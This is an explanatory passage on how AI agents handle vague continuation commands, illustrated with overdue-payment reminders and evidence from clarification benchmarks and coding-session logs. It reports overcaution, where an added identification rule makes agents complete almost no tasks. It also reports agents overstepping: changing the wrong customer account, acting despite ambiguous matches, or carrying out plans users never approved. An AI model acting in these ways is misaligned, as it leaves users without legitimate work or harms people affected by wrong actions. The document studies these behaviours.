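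An agent that prefers checking to asking would do well with Alder but not with Birch, whose plan isn't in the ledger.

### What questions gain and what they cost

Several benchmarks measure whether asking questions improves an agent's work. They remove details from a task, give the full version to a simulated user, and let the agent ask the user questions.

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask first, using 500 reports of software faults that a language model had shortened. When agents were required to ask questions, they fixed up to 74% more of the faults than when they worked from the short version alone. Without that instruction, they almost never asked. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2025 or earlier, but it measures both missed and needless questions. When invited to ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet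 4 failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. Stronger encouragement cut these figures to 18% and 3%, but it led Llama 3.1 70B to ask needlessly on 93% of the complete reports.

Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information because Sonnet 4 looked through the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there. For the reminders, an agent taking this approach would read the ledger and the sent folder before asking the user when Cedar last received an email.

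*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks. On tasks using many different tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete versions without asking and on 78% when it could ask. With complete instructions, it had succeeded on all of them. GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74%, but asked in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Opus. On code repair, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% whether or not it could ask, and asked in only 11% of runs. An agent can do well without asking when the task's files contain enough clues.

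Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than no phrase at all, because it often led to a confident wrong guess, while an obvious gap might prompt a question. The "that" in "keep doing that" is also vague, but its meaning seems clear if the agent has just compiled a list of debtors.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told the agent about interrupting the user. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs and raised its average score by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The average gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the next 142. These averages come from separate sets of runs, but they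 suggest that an agent can ask the more useful questions first if it is told that interruptions are unwelcome.

#### Gaps that appear only during the work

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Most became visible only after the agent had started. The benchmark scores questions by precision, the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that it asks about:

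$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The formula penalises an agent that asks about everything. If it asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%.

With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39%. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3 Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and solved 5% of the tasks. On the coding tasks, every model solved fewer than 10% when it had to work out what to ask. The success rates are low partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. One unresolved gap would also be enough to fail a batch of reminders if the business requires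 every email to be correct.

Looking and asking depended on each other. When the researchers took away the tools for inspecting the database, Opus asked about 11% of the gaps instead of 61%, because it no longer saw the columns and definitions that had prompted its questions. An agent that opens Alder's account may find a part payment it would otherwise have had no reason to ask about, but it would find no such clue in Birch's account.

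Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. On 30 new database tasks, its score rose from 18% to 46% and its success rate from 11% to 24%. Although it trained only on database tasks, its score for questions on coding tasks also rose, from 4% to 12%. This suggests that some of what it learned carried over, though the score was still low.

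All of these benchmarks give the simulated user the missing answer. A business owner asked about Birch may not have it.

### The best moment for a question

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as a task goes on. They inserted the missing information at a chosen point rather than waiting for the agent to ask, and set that point relative to the number of actions the agent needed when it had full instructions. The table shows the percentage of short tool-use tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means what the user wants produced, and "input" means which data or file to use.

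| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |

Information about the goal helped almost as much when it arrived 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but then lost most of its value. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway, though they base this on a gain of three points over 28 combinations of model and task. They also say that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, but their results on code repair contradict this. In code repair, information about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when it arrived at 90%, and answers at 70% and 90% gave better results than no answer for every kind of information.

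Their explanation for the decline is that early actions commit the agent. Let $C(t)$ be the share of its actions by time $t$ that depend on the missing information. The value $V(t)$ of an answer at that time then satisfies

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

if the agent can't undo those actions. Code is usually easy to rewrite, which may be why late answers helped there. For Birch's reminder, $C(t)$ stays at zero while the agent prepares its list and jumps to one when the email goes out. A question about Birch is worth just as much a minute before sending as an hour before, and almost nothing a minute after.

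Models didn't time their own questions well. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A better time to ask is usually right after the user sends a continuation command, when they are probably still at the keyboard and no email has gone out. The agent can also ask then about things it will need later, such as what to do if a customer disputes the amount, because the user may be asleep or in a meeting when that happens.

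### Five ways to check before sending

A lookup is the easiest check. The agent should repeat it just before each email, because Alder might pay between the first and the twentieth.

When an agent asks a question, it has to name the possibilities that are still open. A user who has never heard of the plan will answer "yes" to "Shall I continue?", and so will one who assumes the agent knows about it. The agent can tell these users apart by asking "Has anyone agreed a new date with Birch since 3 March, or is the original one still right?", which may also prompt the user who doesn't know to ask a colleague. The ten wrong account changes that followed an uninformative answer in the tau-bench test show why the wording matters.

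The agent can also state its assumption and go ahead: "I'm treating all three invoices as overdue. The reminders will go out at 3 p.m. unless you stop them." This is less trouble for the user than a question, but it works only if the agent states the assumption and the user can still intervene. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a tool to undo an action and told them they could use it. Twelve acted despite a count of two matches, and 11 of those mentioned the other match in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. Some models also became more willing to act. Being able to undo an email would therefore be of little use unless the software itself showed the user what was waiting to be sent.

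A preview lists each customer, what the agent plans to do, and the evidence for it:

| Customer | Planned email | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Fourth reminder, £400 | Overdue in the ledger on 3 March; not checked since |
| Birch | Fourth reminder, £900 | Unpaid in the ledger today; phone calls not recorded |
| Cedar | Fourth reminder, £650 plus £25 late fee | Unpaid in the ledger today; no waiver on file |

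This preview could expose all three kinds of bad record. The date beside Alder shows the entry is old. The note beside Birch may remind the user of the call, and a user who waived Cedar's fee will see it in the last row. With 20 customers, the agent could put the rows with old or doubtful evidence first, because few people will read every line each week. None of the experiments described here tested such a preview, so its usefulness is still an inference.

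Finally, the user's confirmation can be limited to one exact act. The software would store the recipient, text, amount and an expiry date, and block anything else from being sent under that approval. If the agent edits the email, or Alder's payment arrives, the approval lapses. A summary line such as "late-fee waivers approved" could not lead to a waiver for Alder, because the stored approval is for Cedar.

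Confirmation does not help if the user approves the wrong thing. When the tau-bench search returned both customers, the earlier models still changed the wrong account 67 times after asking the simulated user about it. In 36 of those cases the user had confirmed the agent's choice, and in 28 the user had supplied a detail that belonged to the other customer. Language models played the user and labelled the replies, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people would do this. But people could plausibly make the same error by assuming that the agent has checked the account it proposes.

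### Is it worth asking about Birch?

Since no lookup can settle Birch's case, the agent has to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. Pu and colleagues take the view that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the reminder would be wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, and $c$ the cost of asking, including any delay. If the user is certain to know the answer, the agent should ask when

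$$pL > c.$$

Suppose one customer in 20 has made an unrecorded agreement by phone, a wrong reminder costs £60 in apologies and goodwill, and asking the user takes £1 worth of their time. Then $pL$ is $0.05 \times £60 = £3$, which is more than £1, so the agent should ask. It should go ahead without asking only if the chance of an unrecorded agreement is below one in 60.

But the user may not know. If $q$ is the probability that asking would bring an existing agreement to light, the condition becomes

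$$pqL > c.$$

If the user has heard about 40% of the phone agreements, asking them is worth £1.20, which is barely enough to justify asking. At 20%, it is worth 60p, and the agent should not ask the user. It would do better to ask the colleague who answers the phone, even if that costs £2, because the colleague knows about every call, so asking them is worth the full £3.

A partial record helps less than one might expect. Suppose the business keeps a call log that captures half of the agreements, and the log shows nothing for Birch. The probability of an agreement falls from 5% to

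$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 2.6\%.$$

The expected loss is still about £1.54, so a user who would know the answer is still worth asking.

Birch and Cedar look the same in the agent's records, so it has no reason to suspect one more than the other. It should ask one question that covers everyone: "Has anyone agreed new terms by phone with a customer on this list?" For 20 customers, the expected loss without the question is £60, which easily justifies a question costing £2. Asking 20 separate questions would cost £20 and annoy the user.

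The strict standard would have the agent look or ask again every week. By the same arithmetic, that is not always worthwhile. Once the user has answered, only new agreements matter. If one customer in 100 makes a new agreement each week, the expected loss for a single customer is 60p, which is less than the cost of asking about that customer separately. The expected loss for the whole list is £12, so a single question about the list may still be worthwhile.

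#### When the agent should just send it

There is a good case for sending the reminders without asking. People write "keep doing that" partly because they don't want to repeat the details, and Cedar does owe the money. A mistaken reminder is also fairly harmless if it includes a line asking customers to ignore it when they have paid or agreed other terms. If that line reduces the loss to £10, the expected loss for Birch is only 50p, and the agent should send the email.

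Too much caution can stop agents from completing tasks. In one variation of the tau-bench test, Zhao and colleagues told the agents that a name and zip code did not identify a customer if the search might have missed someone else. Only one customer matched in each task, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together completed 2 of 80 tasks, compared with 67 without the rule. A business whose reminders stopped in the same way would lose far more than it saved by having fewer mistakes to apologize for.

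The calculation depends on $p$, which the agent can't find in the ledger because some agreements were never recorded there. The business has to estimate $p$, perhaps from how often customers reply that they have already agreed something else. The loss can also vary widely. If Birch is the firm's largest customer and a wrong demand might lose £6,000 of business, a £1 question is worthwhile even when the chance of error is one in 5,000.

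A small expected loss doesn't give the agent permission either. Waiving a £25 fee for Alder might be a smaller loss than interrupting the user, but the user never allowed it. The agent can use expected loss to decide whether to check a fact about Birch before sending a reminder the user has authorised, but it has to ask the user before offering Birch new terms.

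## Logs of deployed agents and their users

To decide whether its agent should ask users for clarification, a business needs to know roughly how often the agent makes mistakes in ordinary use. Experiments can't measure this rate because researchers choose the commands and create the problems. Logs record what people type outside of tests. However, most of the detailed public logs come from programmers, and a coding agent's mistakes usually end up in a file rather than in an email to a customer.

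### Questions and objections in coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from developers who chose to log their work with coding agents and publish the logs alongside their code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In those, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

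The log marks interruptions. The paper's example of a clarifying question is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question and a set of options, so the 3% figure is probably based on calls to that tool. If so, an agent that ended an ordinary message with "Should I include Birch?" would not count as having asked.

To identify pushback, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each prompt and the conversation before it, then labelled the prompt a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. The researchers had labelled 100 prompts themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether there was any pushback. Two people working separately had agreed 94% of the time.

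That error rate leaves a lot of room. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that the model labelled as pushback, $f$ the share that it labelled so wrongly, and $m$ the share of real pushback that it missed. The true share is

$$p = q - f + m, \qquad f + m \approx 0.21.$$

With $q = 0.457$, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% (if every error was a false alarm) to about 67% (if every error was a miss). If the model has the same error rate on both kinds of prompt, the share is about 43%. These estimates assume that the model was as accurate on the other prompts as on those 100. Baumann and colleagues advise against taking the labels at face value.

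Even a perfect count of corrections would not show how often a question would have helped. The model's instructions define a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, but the agent couldn't have learned of it by asking before the user changed their mind. A failure report such as "it's still crashing" calls for better code rather than a question. In one session, the agent had overlooked a field in a programming interface, which it could have looked up. In another, the user clearly asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

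Some corrections supply facts that only the user had, but the log shows only how the user replied to what the agent did. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) point out in *SWE-WhatIf* that these replies may no longer fit if the agent acts differently. They therefore built a simulated user from each of 89 recorded sessions, based on what the real user had wanted and what had prompted each request. They replayed every session with two agents, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them scored higher on 52 tasks and lower on 23, on a measure that combined success with how many messages the user had to send.

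So the objections were often worth heeding, at least according to a simulated user. But the second agent knew about them in advance, so the result doesn't show whether asking a question would have revealed them. The controlled tests of clarification address that more directly.

A user's silence is no more reliable as a sign of success, because a user who believes that Alder still owes money will have no reason to object to a fourth reminder.

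### Why Anthropic found more questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the opposite order in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues say their own figure is much lower than Anthropic's and call the difference surprising.

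| | Baumann and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who the users were | Developers who published their logs | Claude Code users in general |
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Median length of a turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Turns that users interrupted | 4.5% | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| Turns in which the agent asked | About 3% | More than users interrupted |

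One likely reason is the counting method. Anthropic had Claude read the surrounding session to work out why it had stopped, a method that can detect questions asked in ordinary prose as well as those asked through a tool.

The work may also have differed. The median turn in SWE-chat was less than half as long, which suggests smaller requests. SWE-chat agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. A different mix of requests could move the average considerably even if agents behaved the same way. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions also come from one repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool. Newer models are a weaker explanation, since the rate of questions in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable for months.

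Neither rate measures whether the agent asked the right thing. Anthropic notes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect the count. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to seek approval (11%). Anthropic's list of five reasons, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include checking whether something about another person is still true.

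Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which people can test before releasing it. But a user who notices a mistake while reminders are going out can only stop the remaining emails, not take back the one already sent to Alder.

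### Which follow-ups need the earlier replies

Users also differ in how much they leave for the history to supply. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations, each with five to ten exchanges, from two public collections. One was WildChat, which holds about 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5 sorted the users' later prompts into three groups:

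- 36.4% were new requests that made sense alone, such as "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?"
- 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example."
- 33.1% referred back without concrete feedback, such as "And does George like it too?"

Huang and colleagues then had four models answer the prompts with different amounts of history, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers. One-sentence summaries of the model's earlier replies led to answers about as good as those with the full history, or better, for three of the four models, and so did the last exchange alone. Keeping only the user's messages met that standard for one model, and deleting all the history didn't meet it for any.

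A model can answer many prompts without the earlier replies because the user's own messages contain the instructions. For example, a model that sees the original request for a code example and then "Use Python instead of Java" can write the example without seeing the Java version.

If a user asks for a story about a lighthouse and then types only "continue", the model can tell the subject from the user's messages but not where the story broke off. The command presumably belongs in the third group, though Huang and colleagues don't give it as an example. In a chat, the last exchange would often be enough, because it contains the unfinished story. But an agent may have spent its last exchange correcting Cedar's email address, while the reminders that "keep doing that" refers to are much further back. It may still be able to reconstruct them from the sent folder, which the models in this study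 didn't have.

Keeping every reply can also cause errors. Huang and colleagues found that errors or habits from earlier replies had carried over into about 14% of GPT-5.2's responses in a sample of 150 conversations. In one example, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for another method, and a model copied over a setting that belonged only to the first. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carried-over errors they tested disappeared. A command to continue is likely to encourage such copying. If the second reminder to Cedar wrongly included the late fee, an agent that uses it as the pattern for the third will include the fee again.

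### How often people type "continue"

No one appears to have published a count of bare commands such as "continue", "yes" or "go ahead" in SWE-chat, WildChat or any similar log. Several studies sort users' later messages, but their categories are too broad to isolate these commands. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), 57.0% of user turns extended or built on the previous task, a category that would include both "continue" and a page of detailed new requirements. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) divides follow-ups in WildChat into new requests, repeated attempts and positive feedback, and "continue" doesn't clearly fit any of these.

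Length filters remove short continuation commands from other analyses. Baumann and colleagues dropped prompts of fewer than 30 characters before grouping the rest by topic, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a study of an older set of conversations, dropped those under 32. "Continue" has 8 characters, "keep doing that" has 15, and "do the same for the others" has 26. Baumann and colleagues kept the short prompts when they sorted prompts by purpose, but they gave the model that did the sorting each prompt without its context. The model probably put many continuation commands in the "other" category, which made up 31.5% of all prompts.

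*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) comes closest to counting how often users say "yes" or "go ahead". It examines 395 occasions in WildChat when the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of the proposals (about 29), implicitly accepted 41.3% and didn't take up 24.3%. The labels describe how users responded at the time, but not how long any permission lasted or how far it extended. An agent that waited for an explicit "yes" would usually not have received one. If it instead treated moving on as consent, it would have had to guess what the user had consented to.

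Two other sources suggest that short, context-dependent messages are common. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes instructions for simulating a programmer, which describe many messages as one to eight words long, such as "yes" or "run the tests". This description is meant for a simulator to follow and includes no frequency. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of requests that implied the action instead of naming it rose by 14.9 percentage points. They conclude that users have come to expect the system to work out more from less. People chose to share these conversations, so private ones may differ.

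Anyone could search public logs for the exact words, but the count would need cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that a single template for generating image prompts or playing a chat character can dominate such data. The most common template opens 6.27% of all conversations in the large WildChat collection. Simulated sessions would also distort the count. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an older scripted simulator often had no suitable line left when agents strayed from the recorded path, so it accepted whatever the agent had done or told it to continue.

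Even an accurate total would mix easy cases with hard ones. "Continue" needs hardly any interpretation after a reply that stopped mid-sentence. The relevant count for the reminders is how often the command refers to work from an earlier session or work that affects someone outside the conversation.

### What users report about long sessions

Huang and colleagues quote complaints that people posted online about long chats. One user found the replies "less precise, more repetitive, and sometimes subtly wrong", and another advised starting over after three to five responses. Researchers can use such case reports to spot a problem but not to estimate how common it is, because people post when something annoys them and nobody knows how many similar sessions went well.

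The same limits would apply to a user's report that an agent had redone finished work after compaction, or had acted on a plan the user never approved. Even if the details were correct, it would take a replay to show whether compaction caused the behavior.

In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent calls a tool named ExitPlanMode when it has finished its plan and is ready to start. In SWE-chat, that tool accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted, so users evidently do stop agents that are about to act on a plan. If a handoff summary kept the plan but omitted the interruption, the next instance would have an unapproved plan that looked ready to carry out. Baumann and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

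### What a transcript leaves out

A log of the reminders would contain "Keep doing that", the three emails that followed and perhaps nothing more from the user. The user may have wanted exactly those emails, not read them, or not known about Birch's plan. Anthropic had this problem in a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It could not observe what happened to the work or ask users whether they got what they wanted, so it used a model to judge success from the transcript, supported where possible by evidence such as passing tests. There is no such test for the reminders, because mail server records can show that Alder's email arrived but not whether Alder owed anything.

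A complete transcript can also mislead, because it may include messages the agent could no longer see. Suppose it contains a message in which the user waived Cedar's late fee and, three weeks later, a reminder from the agent that charges it. The agent seems to have ignored an instruction, but compaction may have removed the message from its context before it wrote the reminder, and the transcript alone wouldn't show that.

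Developers in SWE-chat publish a session's record when they commit code, so sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything the agent did may be missing from the logs. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make agents look more successful than they are.

The largest gap in these logs is in work that involves other people. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that outside developers had built on Claude. Almost half were for software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance each accounted for no more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

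In one group of calls, agents automatically sent meeting reminders. Claude scored these at 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, which seems reasonable for a typical meeting reminder. The risk of a payment reminder depends on facts such as whether Alder has paid, which the call may not include. Anthropic also couldn't reliably link the calls into sessions, so its data can't show whether an email was the first to that customer or the fourth, or whether it was sent because someone had typed "keep doing that".
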